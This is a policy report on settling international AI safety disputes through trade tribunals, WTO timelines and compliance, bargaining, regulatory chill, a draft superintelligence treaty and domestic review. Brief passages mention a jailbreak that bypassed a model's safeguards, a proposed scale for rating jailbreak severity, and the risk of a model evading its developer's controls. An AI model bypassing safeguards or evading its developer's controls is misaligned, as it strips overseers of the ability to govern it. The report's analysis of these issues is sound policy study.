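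Governments would also have to accept rulings they dislike. LexisNexis reported that the United States appealed the Inflation Reduction Act ruling. The Appellate Body cannot hear appeals, so the panel's reasoning has no binding force. Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators under the MPIA, but the United States has not. A new tribunal with a 60-day deadline would have the same problem unless its members gave up the power to block a result.

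Supporters can argue that even the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have reason to accept such a tribunal, because both have AI companies with customers abroad and object when other governments shut those companies out. Each would lose some freedom to restrict foreign models and gain some protection for its own. Whether a government finds that exchange attractive depends on how it weighs its exporters against its security agencies, and the agencies have prevailed in most of the disputes so far.

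Finally, the judges would need usable evidence before the deadline. A government would have to disclose, at least to the tribunal, why it considers a model dangerous, and the developer would have to give independent testers access to the model. If either could withhold decisive evidence past the deadline, the tribunal would have to guess or extend the deadline. The deadlines would therefore have to bind the parties as well as the judges, with a penalty for delay, such as a presumption against the side that withholds evidence.

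## The case against sending AI safety disputes to trade tribunals

Opponents of a trade-style tribunal doubt that governments would accept such deadlines, and many would object to the tribunal even if governments did. Some would rather settle disputes by bargaining. Others fear that the threat of a lawsuit would keep governments from restricting dangerous models. A third group wants disputes decided in an orderly way, but by an arms-control body or a domestic court.

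### Bargaining instead of judging

The most powerful advocate of bargaining is Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, whose office defends the United States in WTO cases. *Jamieson Greer on Remaking the Global Trade Order* (2025) quotes his New York Times essay, *Why We Remade the Global Order*, in which he rejects the "drawn-out dispute settlement process favored by the old guard of trade bureaucrats". He would instead monitor whether trading partners keep their promises, and quickly raise tariffs on those that do not. The essay presents the 2025 deal between the United States and the European Union as a model. In a later speech, *Don’t Let International Law Get In the Way of Peace and Prosperity*, Greer warned against "expansive and unsustainable concepts of international law".

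Greer's essay is about market access, but its reasoning also applies to AI because delay favors the government that imposed the restriction. That government can keep the restriction in force while the case runs, and a WTO panel will not make it pay for the sales a foreign supplier lost in the meantime. If the restricted model is obsolete by the time the panel rules, the government can comply and give up almost nothing. A supplier that foresees this has little reason to ask its own government to sue.

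Negotiators can also agree to change the product. The Commerce Department lifted the June 2026 export control after 18 days, and by then Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5. A court could only have upheld the control or struck it down.

The episode also prompted work on a common standard. Anthropic wrote afterwards that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, meaning a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

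- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could get hold of it

By Anthropic's account, the technique in the June dispute would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. If governments accepted such a scale, they and the developers could settle many disputes without a judge.

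Bargaining was quick again in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that top AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on September 29. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

However, the outcome of a bargain depends more on how strong the parties are than on how dangerous the model is. Greer calls access to the American market a "mighty carrot" and a tariff a "formidable stick", and a small country that loses access to a foreign model has neither. Tariffs also work equally well against honest and dishonest restrictions, so a government that has found a real flaw in a foreign model might have to admit the model anyway to protect its car exports. *Rewriting Trade History* (2025), a reply to Greer from the South Centre, an organization of developing countries,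 argues that he plays down the harm of dismantling agreed rules.

Bargaining also produces uneven treatment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that Anthropic was not the only company offering models with advanced cyber capabilities. If the administration had treated similar cases the same way, it would have sent letters to other developers too. Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, called the situation "very ad hoc" in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

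Supporters of a tribunal can reply that the prospect of a ruling would make such bargains fairer, but only if the ruling would come soon enough to worry the government.

### Regulatory chill

Regulatory chill occurs when a government drops, weakens or delays a rule because it fears a legal challenge. Even a challenge that would fail can have this effect, because defending an investment claim can cost a government millions of dollars in legal fees and may take years.

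A company can challenge an AI safety restriction for being too strict, but it is hard to imagine a trade or investment claim against a government for letting a dangerous model in. An official who is unsure whether a model is dangerous therefore knows that banning it may lead to a lawsuit and that admitting it almost certainly will not. Officials will often be unsure, because safety measures are supposed to prevent harm before it occurs.

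Bot Populi, an online publication critical of large technology companies, applies this argument to the WTO negotiations on electronic commerce. It opposes any clause that would stop governments from requiring companies to disclose source code, because regulators may need the code to hold AI systems accountable. It warns that clauses guaranteeing free data flows would make it harder to protect personal data and meet national security obligations. It also considers the draft's security exception far too narrow to cover AI in critical public infrastructure, because it reads the exception as limited to nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime. That reading omits the exception's reference to other emergencies in international relations.

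The source code clause in the 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada could directly affect AI safety. It forbids governments to demand source code as a condition of selling software, but lets regulators obtain the code for a specific investigation or examination. A rule requiring routine inspection of every advanced model before release might not fit that exception, and a cautious government lawyer could advise against it. The same general concern led the United States to withdraw its support for WTO proposals on source code and data flows in October 2023, when it said it wanted room for its own policy debate.

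The best-known example of chill comes from New Zealand's plain packaging law for cigarettes. In February 2013, the government announced that it would require plain packaging but would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to a similar Australian law, including an investment claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris. Arbitrators dismissed that claim in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its law nine months later. Drafting and debate would have taken up part of those three and a half years anyway, but the failed claim against Australia still helped to delay New Zealand's law.

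Broader studies reach different conclusions. In a 2016 study, Canadian legal scholars Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott interviewed Ontario officials and found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposed environmental rules to take account of trade and investment law. Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics found no clear evidence of chill in health, safety and environmental regulation. Researchers may miss some of the effect, because rules that officials never propose leave no record.

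There is little sign that complaints in WTO committees deter digital regulation. China has kept its Cybersecurity Law despite 26 complaints, and the EU kept the AI Act's source code provision after China asked for its removal. But committee complaints carry no penalty, and China and the EU can afford to litigate. A small country that wants to restrict a model from one of the world's richest companies is in a position more like New Zealand's.

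Supporters of a tribunal can answer that how much the threat of a case discourages governments from regulating depends on the remedy. An AI tribunal could, like the WTO, require a government to change its measure without awarding damages. But as advocates of bargaining point out, a government that never pays for past losses gains from delay. Damages would make governments take a case seriously from the start, though they would also deter some from adopting safety measures.

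A threat of trade litigation strong enough to deter pretextual bans would probably deter some honest measures too, since those may also rest on thin evidence when a model is new. Supporters also want some deterrence, and would count it as a success if a government dropped a ban because it had no evidence.

### Article XI of the superintelligence treaty

Trade judges ask a government to justify interfering with commerce. People who see advanced AI as a threat to human survival would prefer a body that starts by considering the danger. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, have drafted a detailed plan for one. The plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers disputes in Article XI.

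A government that suspects another of breaking the agreement, or finds its conduct ambiguous, starts the procedure by notifying that government. It also shares the concern with the Executive Council and with the Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical body. The notified government must then answer within the 36-hour and five-day limits.

If that does not resolve the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council shares any relevant information it has. It can also ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

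The complainant can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the Council approves, the host government must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Both governments have to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

When the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other parties take "protective actions".

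The time limits cover the exchange between the two governments and access for inspectors, but the Council has no deadline for a decision. It would also begin with only two members, the United States and China, which would have to agree on every proactive decision. Each could therefore probably block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version from If Anyone Builds It, keeps the time limits but avoids this problem with a 15-member Council that decides most matters by majority.

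The drafters based Article XI on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a government ten days to answer a request for clarification. They shortened this to five days because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five may be too long. The Council's role as mediator also comes from the convention. The convention's council can offer its good offices, call on the parties to start a settlement process and recommend a time limit. The convention also encourages governments to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice. In serious cases, the convention's council can recommend remedies, including sanctions, and bring the matter before the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

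Short deadlines have not been enough to settle disputes under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Forty-five governments used its procedure requiring a reply within ten days to question Russia in October 2021 about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied in time, largely with questions of its own, and the two sides came no closer to agreement. No government requested a challenge inspection during the convention's first 25 years.

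The drafters want speed because Article XII of the draft lets a party take protective actions itself if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, a government should first try steps such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the Council reviews the action. Other parties can complain under Article XI if they think a government has misused this right.

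A government can act without waiting for the Council. The drafters concede that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it considers necessary for its security. The short deadlines can only encourage governments to wait.

Article XI would be of little use to a supplier shut out of a market by a restriction. It lets one government accuse another of restricting AI too little, whereas a trade complainant argues that a restriction goes too far. The agreement could still prevent some trade disputes, since a complainant could hardly call a limit protectionist if its own government had accepted the same one. Disputes over data security, like the one about DeepSeek, would remain. The drafters also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

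### Review at home

Anthropic would prefer to settle such questions under domestic law. On the day of the June order, it called for a transparent process, set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should have legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

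Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) describes how such a process could work. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations and earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and independent evaluators would review the results. Under one option, an agency could intervene only if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe.

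The framework also lists ways to prevent abuse. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. In an imminent emergency it could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could challenge remedies in an expedited procedure. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, which would provide some of the protection of a non-discrimination clause in a trade treaty.

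The superintelligence draft has a similar provision. In urgent cases the Director-General can change the training limits immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Both designs make the government or regulator defend an emergency measure quickly or lose it. In a trade case, by contrast, the measure normally stays in force until the complainant wins.

By October, Anthropic had turned its ideas into a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would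 have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the release, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Under such a law, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that the reported bypass could cause a disaster on that scale, instead of shutting down Fable 5 with a letter. If Anthropic's description of the bypass is accurate, Commerce would probably have failed.

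Even some of Anthropic's critics support a statute. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* attacks the company for favoring government licensing, but it asks Congress for a law with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. Others distrust a process that a developer helped design. Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry". The draft bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

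Congress may not pass anything close to Anthropic's bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that voters appear to want action on AI. But Bot Mutiny reports that some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than a Senate bill under negotiation would give it. The eventual law could give agencies more discretion than Anthropic wants.

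Supporters of an international tribunal have the more basic objection that a legislature can write protectionism into the statute itself, and a judge who applies the statute faithfully will then enforce it. An American law would also not help an American developer whose model another country had banned. Even within the United States, Anthropic's framework gives developers the right to challenge a remedy but does not mention customers such as Legion LegalTech or foreign governments.

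### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five points, most of which the record of existing tribunals can help to test.

- How long do cases really take? Supporters of a tribunal think firm deadlines would hold, while opponents expect governments to stretch them whenever a case matters. To help a single banned model, a full ruling would have to come within one model generation.
- Do governments obey rulings they dislike? If they comply only when it is cheap, a tribunal adds little to bargaining. If they often comply at some cost, even countries without much economic power could gain from it.
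- Should companies be able to complain directly? They could start a case sooner than a government would, and they could bring cases that their government would drop for diplomatic reasons. More claims would also mean more chill, especially if companies could win damages.
- Can trade judges weigh evidence about AI? They would have to judge secret test results for a technology that changes during the case. Opponents would leave this to technical bodies, while supporters think judges could rely on independent experts, as they have in disputes over food and health.
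- Can temporary orders fill the gap? If a tribunal could suspend a restriction within days, the length of the full case would matter much less. A wrong suspension, however, could release a dangerous model, and in the case of downloadable models nobody could recall the copies. A wrong refusal would cost the developer sales, for which money could at least partly compensate.

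## How long World Trade Organization cases take

On average, a WTO panel report comes nearly two years after the complaint, and the losing government then gets most of another year to comply. The treaty's time limits allow about 11 months for the report. An AI model stays current for two to five months, so even if a case met every time limit, the ruling would come too late to help a banned model.

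*Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) has the most complete averages. It covers the 595 complaints that governments filed between January 1995 and July 2020, or 623 if each pair of opposing governments counts separately. Its data set extends the 529 such pairs described in *The WTO Dispute Settlement System 1995-2016* (Johannesson and Mavroidis, 2016). *Cracks in the 'Crown Jewel'* (Raghu Ram, 2018) examines 188 panels and 137 appeals up to June 2018 and tracks how the delays grew.

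### From the complaint to a panel

A case opens when one government formally asks another for consultations. The complainant must normally wait 60 days before it can request a panel. On average, 5.4 months pass between the request for consultations and the establishment of the panel, according to Hoekman and colleagues. Some of this delay is voluntary, because a complainant may prefer to keep talking. About half of recent complaints ended in a settlement at this stage, down from almost two thirds in the WTO's early years.

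Brazil's current complaint against the United States, DS646, shows how months can pass during a case. Brazil filed it on July 27, 2026 (Mann, 2026, *Brazil WTO Complaint Targets US Tariffs as Election Looms*). It challenges a 25% duty on most Brazilian products and another of 12.5%, which the United States imposed over allegations about forced labor. The duties affect $9.3 billion of exports (Lima, 2026, *EUA barram primeira tentativa do Brasil de abrir painel na OMC*).

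The two governments held consultations on September 25, the 60th day. The DSB considered Brazil's panel request on November 24, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil still had no panel four months after filing. It can ask again on December 17, and the United States cannot block a second request.

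If Canada had filed a complaint on June 12, the day the United States cut foreigners off from Fable 5, and the case had moved at this pace, Canada would have got its panel around November 2. That is four months after the order ended and a week before Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2.

The United States was the main supporter of strict time limits when governments negotiated the DSU. Section 301 of its Trade Act lets it punish foreign trade practices on its own authority and sets deadlines for doing so. Hoekman and colleagues explain that negotiators copied those deadlines, hoping the United States would bring its disputes to the WTO instead. The duties in DS646 resulted from two Section 301 investigations, as Xinhua's *Brazil initiates WTO dispute consultations over additional duties imposed by U.S.* (2026) reported.

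Once the DSB has established a panel, the governments have 20 days to agree on its three members. After that, either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them within 10 days. Raghu Ram found that filling a panel took 54 days on average in 1995–99, 116 days in 2010–14 and 99 days from 2015 to mid-2018. The DSU sets no deadline for filling a panel, so one can stay empty for as long as neither side asks the Director-General to choose its members.

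The WTO Secretariat proposes panel candidates, and governments often reject them, although the DSU allows this only for compelling reasons. Citizens of the disputing countries, or of third parties (governments that join a case to give their views), cannot serve unless both sides agree. The Director-General has ended up making the appointments for about 70% of panels.

Finding panelists for an AI case could be especially hard. Thirty-four governments joined as third parties in the dispute over Australia's plain packaging law for cigarettes, and a case about advanced AI might attract similar interest. If the United States, China and the EU all took part, their citizens could serve on the panel only with both sides' consent. Without that consent, the panel could not draw on much of the world's AI expertise.

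### The panel report and the appeal

A panel has six months from its composition to give the parties its final report, and nine months from its establishment to circulate the report to all WTO members. Hoekman and colleagues put the actual average at 17.1 months. Johannesson (2018), in *Settling disputes at the World Trade Organization*, finds an average of 385 days from composition for disputes up to 2015. Adding about three months for choosing the panelists gives 15 or 16 months, which is close to the 17.1-month average.

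If the DSB establishes Brazil's panel on December 17, the panel's report would be due by mid-September 2027 under the nine-month limit. At the average pace, it would come in May 2028.

Panels have become much slower since the 1990s. According to Raghu Ram, panels established in 1995–99 overran the nine-month limit by an average of 87 days. Those established between 2015 and mid-2018 overran it by an average of 420 days, so they took about 23 months. Only three of the 140 panels established from 2000 onward met both limits, although seven were still at work when Raghu Ram counted. The Cato Institute found that the WTO's first ten panel reports took between 226 and 455 days from the panel's establishment, while the ten most recent as of November 2019 took between 365 and 1,117.

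No comparable averages seem to exist for the years since mid-2020. Governments now file fewer complaints than in the late 1990s, when they filed about 40 a year. They filed nine in 2021 and eight in 2022, according to the WTO's annual report, and 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

The lighter caseload has not obviously made panels faster. The only panel the DSB established in 2022, on Australian duties on Chinese goods, took 25 months and reported in March 2024. A panel on American origin-labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong took 22 months, from February 2021 to December 2022.

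The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding normally allows 60 days for an appeal, and 90 at most. While the Appellate Body was functioning, appeals took 4.3 months on average. Appeals also became slower over time, and those that began between 2015 and mid-2018 took about seven months, or five and a half excluding the very large disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing.

### After the ruling

A losing government that cannot comply immediately gets a reasonable period of time to do so. The two sides can agree on its length, or an arbitrator can set it, with 15 months as a guideline. Agreed periods have averaged 9.7 months and arbitrated ones 11.5 months. Arbitrators tend to choose a period about midway between what the two sides want, so a losing government gains by asking for more time than it needs.

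The time a government is given to comply also depends on what it has to change. Hong (2015), in *The Patterns and Determinants of Reasonable Period of Time for Implementation*, studied 81 periods set by agreement and 27 set by arbitration from 1995 to 2014. Periods were longer when compliance required legislation than when an agency could act alone. This would help a complainant in a case like Fable 5's, because the Commerce Department imposed and lifted its controls by letter and would have difficulty arguing that it needed a year. The EU, by contrast, would have to pass new legislation to change the AI Act.

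If the two sides disagree about whether the government has complied, a compliance panel decides. It should report within 90 days but takes 13.2 months on average, even though the original panelists usually serve again. Of the 37 compliance disputes that Raghu Ram examined, only one produced a report on time. An AI case could easily reach this stage, because a government that lost a case over a ban might replace it with a narrower restriction, and the complainant would have to go back to a panel to challenge it.

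A complainant that also wins the compliance ruling can ask to retaliate. If the other side disputes the amount, an arbitrator should settle it within 60 days of the end of the compliance period. That limit often makes little sense, because governments tend to wait for the compliance ruling first. In a dispute over American labels for tuna, the 60 days ran out in September 2013, but the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) did not refer the matter to arbitration until March 2016. Canada complained to the DSB in May 2015 that its case against American meat labels had taken five and a half years to reach the retaliation stage.

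### The stages added up

Using the averages from Hoekman and colleagues, a case that goes through every stage before retaliation adds up as follows, in months:

| Stage | Treaty limit | Running total | Average taken | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations, until the DSB establishes a panel | 2 | 2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Panel | 9 | 11 | 17.1 | 22.5 |
| Appeal | 3 | 14 | 4.3 | 26.8 |
| Reasonable period of time, if arbitrated | 15 | 29 | 11.5 | 38.3 |
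| Compliance panel | 3 | 32 | 13.2 | 51.5 |
| Appeal on compliance | 3 | 35 | 5.4 | 56.9 |

The totals are rough because each average covers only the cases that reached that stage, and the sum leaves out the weeks that members can take to adopt a report. The two months for consultations are a minimum, and the 15 months for compliance are a guideline. Individual cases can take much longer than average. In an example from the Cato Institute, South Korea's complaint about American duties on washing machines took 52 months from the request for consultations to the end of the compliance period, compared with an average of about 38.

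These figures show that the WTO is too slow for emergencies. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, less than a third of the time a complainant must normally wait before requesting a panel.

These timelines also rule out WTO dispute settlement for a ban on a single model. By the time an average panel reports, developers will have gone through four to eleven model generations. Even a case that met every deadline would be too slow, because 11 months is at least two generations. The Cato Institute says governments can get a "free pass" of three years or more for illegal protectionist measures while a case is running, and an AI restriction can do its damage in much less time than that.

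A slow ruling could still matter if the disputed measure is a standing rule. If China had filed a complaint against the EU's AI Act on August 1, 2024, the day it came into force, a panel working at the average pace would have reported in June 2026. Without an appeal, the EU's time to comply would run out around June 2027. The Act will probably still be in force then, but most of the panel's evidence would concern outdated systems.

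### Why the limits slip

A panel that misses the six-month limit only has to tell the DSB why in writing and estimate when it will finish. Raghu Ram sorted the reasons given in these letters but warned that their wording is often vague. From 2000 to 2009, panels most often cited the complexity of the case. From 2010 to 2014, the most common reason was a timetable the panel had agreed with the parties, cited in 21 of 39 disputes. From 2015 to mid-2018, it was a shortage of staff, cited in 11 of 23 disputes.

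Cases have grown more complex partly because governments submit more material. The average dispute had 94 exhibits in the WTO's first five years and about 300 in 2009–14, even excluding the aircraft cases. The panelists who read this material usually have other full-time jobs, and those who are government officials receive no fee, as Johannesson points out. Panelists rely heavily on the Secretariat's lawyers for research and drafting.

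When the Secretariat's lawyers are busy, the panel has to wait. In 2015 South Korea challenged American duties on steel pipes for oil wells. The panel was complete by July 13, but the Secretariat told South Korea that work would not begin until the end of 2016. South Korea protested that its companies were losing $10 million a month and might be out of business before the panel reported, which would make even a favorable ruling "an afterthought". An AI developer whose model was banned could likewise object that a ruling would come too late to help.

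The WTO must publish each report in English, French and Spanish at the same time, so a finished report can be delayed by translation. Until 2014, translation was one of the two most common reasons for late appeal rulings. Panels that need scientific advice must also choose experts, consult the governments in the dispute about the choice, and wait for the experts' answers. An AI safety case would almost certainly need such advice.

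Governments often ask for more time. If they insist on the longest period for every step in the DSU's model timetable, they add five weeks to the six months. A complainant can also have the panel suspend its work for up to a year while the two sides negotiate. Some governments have asked panels to wait for the outcome of a related case.

Adoption of a report can be delayed even after the panel has finished it. On July 28, 2026, a panel circulated its report on Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles. China and Turkey have repeatedly asked the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) to postpone adoption, most recently until December 17, because they are still trying to settle.

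More money could fix the staff shortage, and a change in the publication rules could remove the wait for translations. Governments' own requests for more time are harder to deal with, because a defending government gains from delay and a complainant may agree to it if it needs more time for its own arguments. Firm deadlines would work only if the tribunal could refuse extensions that both sides wanted.

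### The track for urgent cases

The DSU's track for urgent cases cuts the wait before a panel request to 20 days and the panel's work to three months, but does not shorten the time for choosing panelists. An urgent case would take about eight months if the two DSB meetings took a month and choosing the panel took 99 days, the recent average.

The Dispute Settlement Understanding requires panels and the Appellate Body to make "every effort" to speed up urgent cases, but it sets no shorter time limit for urgent appeals. Raghu Ram reads the wording as only a duty to try.

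Nobody seems to have published a count of how often complainants have invoked the urgent track, but it must rarely have worked as intended. It aims for a panel report within three months, and hardly any panel since 2000 has met even the ordinary six-month limit.

Other fast tracks have a similar record. In disputes over prohibited subsidies, such as those conditional on exports, panels should report within 90 days of their composition. Raghu Ram found that panels had followed this rule in only a few cases and apparently ignored it in others, including Brazil's challenge to American cotton subsidies.

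The WTO's government procurement agreement once had a faster schedule that would have suited AI disputes better. Panels had to try to report within four months of being formed, or within seven if they were delayed. Raghu Ram suggests that the drafters wanted a ruling before the government had finished its purchase, because a later one would be of little use. Only one dispute used these rules, and the members dropped them when they revised the agreement in 2012.

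### Permanent panelists and other ways to save time

Some trade lawyers want the WTO to appoint permanent panelists instead of appointing them case by case. Two thirds of all panelists have served only once or twice, according to Hoekman and colleagues. Giorgio Sacerdoti, a former Appellate Body member whose views Raghu Ram discusses, argues that a system run largely by diplomats and officials is no longer suited to such legalistic disputes.

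Johannesson tried to estimate how much time permanent panels would save. The WTO has never had one, so Johannesson examined the effects of experience on earlier panels and experience working together, both of which permanent panelists would have. The regressions controlled for other likely causes of delay, such as the number of third parties and the use of experts. Experience on earlier panels made no difference to how long a panel took. Panels whose members had served together finished about 40 days sooner, roughly a tenth of the average panel's length.

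That result is uncertain. Johannesson also measured each panel's time divided by the square root of the number of claims, because the later claims in a case usually take less work than the first. On this measure, a panel that spends 100 days on four claims scores 50. Panels whose members had served together did no better on it than others.

However, the 40 days leave out what could be the largest saving, because Johannesson started counting at composition. A fully permanent panel would also avoid most of the roughly three months that governments now spend choosing panelists. The Cato Institute's proposal would save less of this time because it would make only the chairs permanent, but it would leave the other two seats open for specialists, which might matter in a case about AI.

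The Cato Institute would also let complainants skip consultations if they gave perhaps 30 days' notice, and would abolish the right to block the first panel request. Panels would normally hold one hearing instead of two and would no longer send the parties a draft for comment, a step that takes about 48 days. Losing governments would generally get six months to a year to comply. The Cato Institute thinks the washing machine case should have taken two and a half to three years with these changes.

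Even with generous assumptions about how much time could be saved, the WTO would be too slow for a dispute over a single model. Replacing the usual consultations with 30 days' notice would save about four and a half months on average. Permanent panelists would save a little over three months on appointments and perhaps 40 days on deliberation, and dropping the draft would save another month and a half. If none of these savings overlapped, the average time to a panel report would fall from 22.5 months to about 12.

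## Whether governments obey, and what the loss of the Appellate Body changed

Until 2019, governments that lost a WTO case eventually complied about four times out of five. Since then, most losing governments have been able to keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Whether a ruling on an AI safety measure would be binding now depends mainly on which two governments are in the dispute.

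### How often losing governments comply

Measuring compliance directly would mean checking every amended law against the ruling that prompted it. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, instead counted how often winning governments asked the DSB for permission to retaliate, which they can do if the loser does not comply. Where the winner made no request, Reich assumed that the loser had complied.

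Reich counted 141 disputes from 1995 to 2015 in which WTO judges found at least one violation. The winning complainants asked to retaliate in 27 of them, or 19%. Some disputes had several complainants, so Reich also counted by winning complainant and found 38 requests from 192 winners, or 20%. By either count, the estimated compliance rate is about 80%.

Counting retaliation requests can overstate or understate non-compliance. Some governments comply after the winner asks to retaliate, but Reich still counts them as failures. In other disputes, the winner tolerates non-compliance for diplomatic reasons and never asks. The Appellate Body ruled on American duties on Japanese hot-rolled steel in July 2001, and the United States was still filing status reports on the case in November 2026, according to the WTO. Reich's list contains no retaliation request from Japan in that dispute, so the method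 counts it as a success.

Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal affairs division, reached a similarly favorable result in a 2007 article in the Journal of International Economic Law. He reviewed 109 adopted rulings, about 90% of which had found violations. Nearly every losing government had said it would comply, and most had already done so. As a WTO official, Wilson had an interest in the system's reputation, but his result is consistent with that of Reich, an outside academic.

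Both studies measure whether governments comply eventually, and prompt compliance is less common. By the end of 2016, compliance panels had issued 36 reports, only three of which found that the losing government had fully complied. Reich doubts that so many governments misunderstood their obligations in good faith, and suspects that many used the procedure to gain time. The figure may exaggerate the problem, because governments that won the original dispute probably start compliance proceedings only when they expect to win again. Even so, the winner later requested retaliation in 21 of the 33 cases of non-compliance.

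A few cases seem to continue almost indefinitely. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the 243rd addendum to a US status report on a copyright ruling from 2000. It also lists the 206th addendum to the EU's own report on its approvals of genetically modified products, over which it lost a case in 2006.

The United States has the worst compliance record. It was the target of 26 of the 38 retaliation requests, and more than a third of the complainants that won against it went on to request retaliation. Of the 117 complainants that won against other members, 12 did so, or about 10%. Six of those 12 requests were against the EU. China had received none by 2015, although it had lost far fewer cases. The first request against China came in July 2020, when the United States asked to retaliate over Chinese farm subsidies.

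Compliance also depends on who has to act. In a 2014 study of American losses at the WTO, the legal scholars Rachel Brewster and Adam Chilton found that the United States was more likely to comply when the executive branch could make the change without Congress. This suggests that an agency order like the one against Fable 5 would be much easier to reverse than a ban passed by Congress.

### Why delay costs so little

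Because WTO remedies apply only to the future, a losing government owes nothing for the trade it blocked before the end of the reasonable period of time for compliance. Compensation under the Dispute Settlement Understanding is voluntary and usually means lower tariffs on other products, which the government can offer while it continues to break the rules.

If the loser still does not comply, the winner can retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The DSB grants permission unless every member objects, but the retaliation may not exceed the value of the trade the winner is losing.

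Suppose a ban on a foreign AI model costs the supplier's country $100 million a year. An average case that goes through every stage takes almost five years to reach retaliation, and by then the country has lost about $475 million. It can then impose duties that cost the other side $100 million a year until the ban ends, but it never recovers the $475 million. If the ban covers only a single model, the permitted retaliation could be much smaller, because arbitrators usually estimate the annual loss at the end of the compliance period, when the model would be obsolete and its lost sales might be close to zero.

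Reich also points out that a government known for stalling keeps the benefits of its violations for longer and discourages other governments from suing, since they can expect an expensive case. Some will accept a compromise instead.

Retaliation works best for countries that buy a lot from the country that lost the case. In December 2015, arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate against the United States by about $1 billion a year over its meat labeling rules. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork 11 days later, before either country had raised a tariff.

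Antigua and Barbuda had a different experience in a case more like an AI dispute. In 2003 it challenged American restrictions on online gambling, a digital service that its companies sold from abroad. It won, and in 2007 arbitrators set its losses at $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would have hurt mainly Antigua's own consumers, so the arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead. The DSB gave final permission in 2013, but Antigua seems never to have used it, and the United States did not open its market. A small country whose citizens had lost access to an American model would have as little leverage.

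### How the Appellate Body lost its quorum

The Appellate Body was designed to have seven members serving four-year terms, with three hearing each appeal. The DSB appoints members by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment.

American resistance to the Appellate Body began before Donald Trump took office. *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025) describes how the Obama administration refused the American member, Jennifer Hillman, a second term in 2011 and blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, in 2016. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and the Biden administration continued to do so. On December 11, 2019, the Appellate Body went from three members to one and could no longer take new appeals. The last member left a year later.

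The United States complains that Appellate Body judges missed the 90-day limit, gave opinions on matters they did not need to decide, and reviewed panels' findings of fact when they should have reviewed only the law (Pahis, 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*). American officials also say the judges created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and in October 2026 they listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Okim and Akpamgbo think resentment over lost cases, particularly against China, also contributed to these objections.

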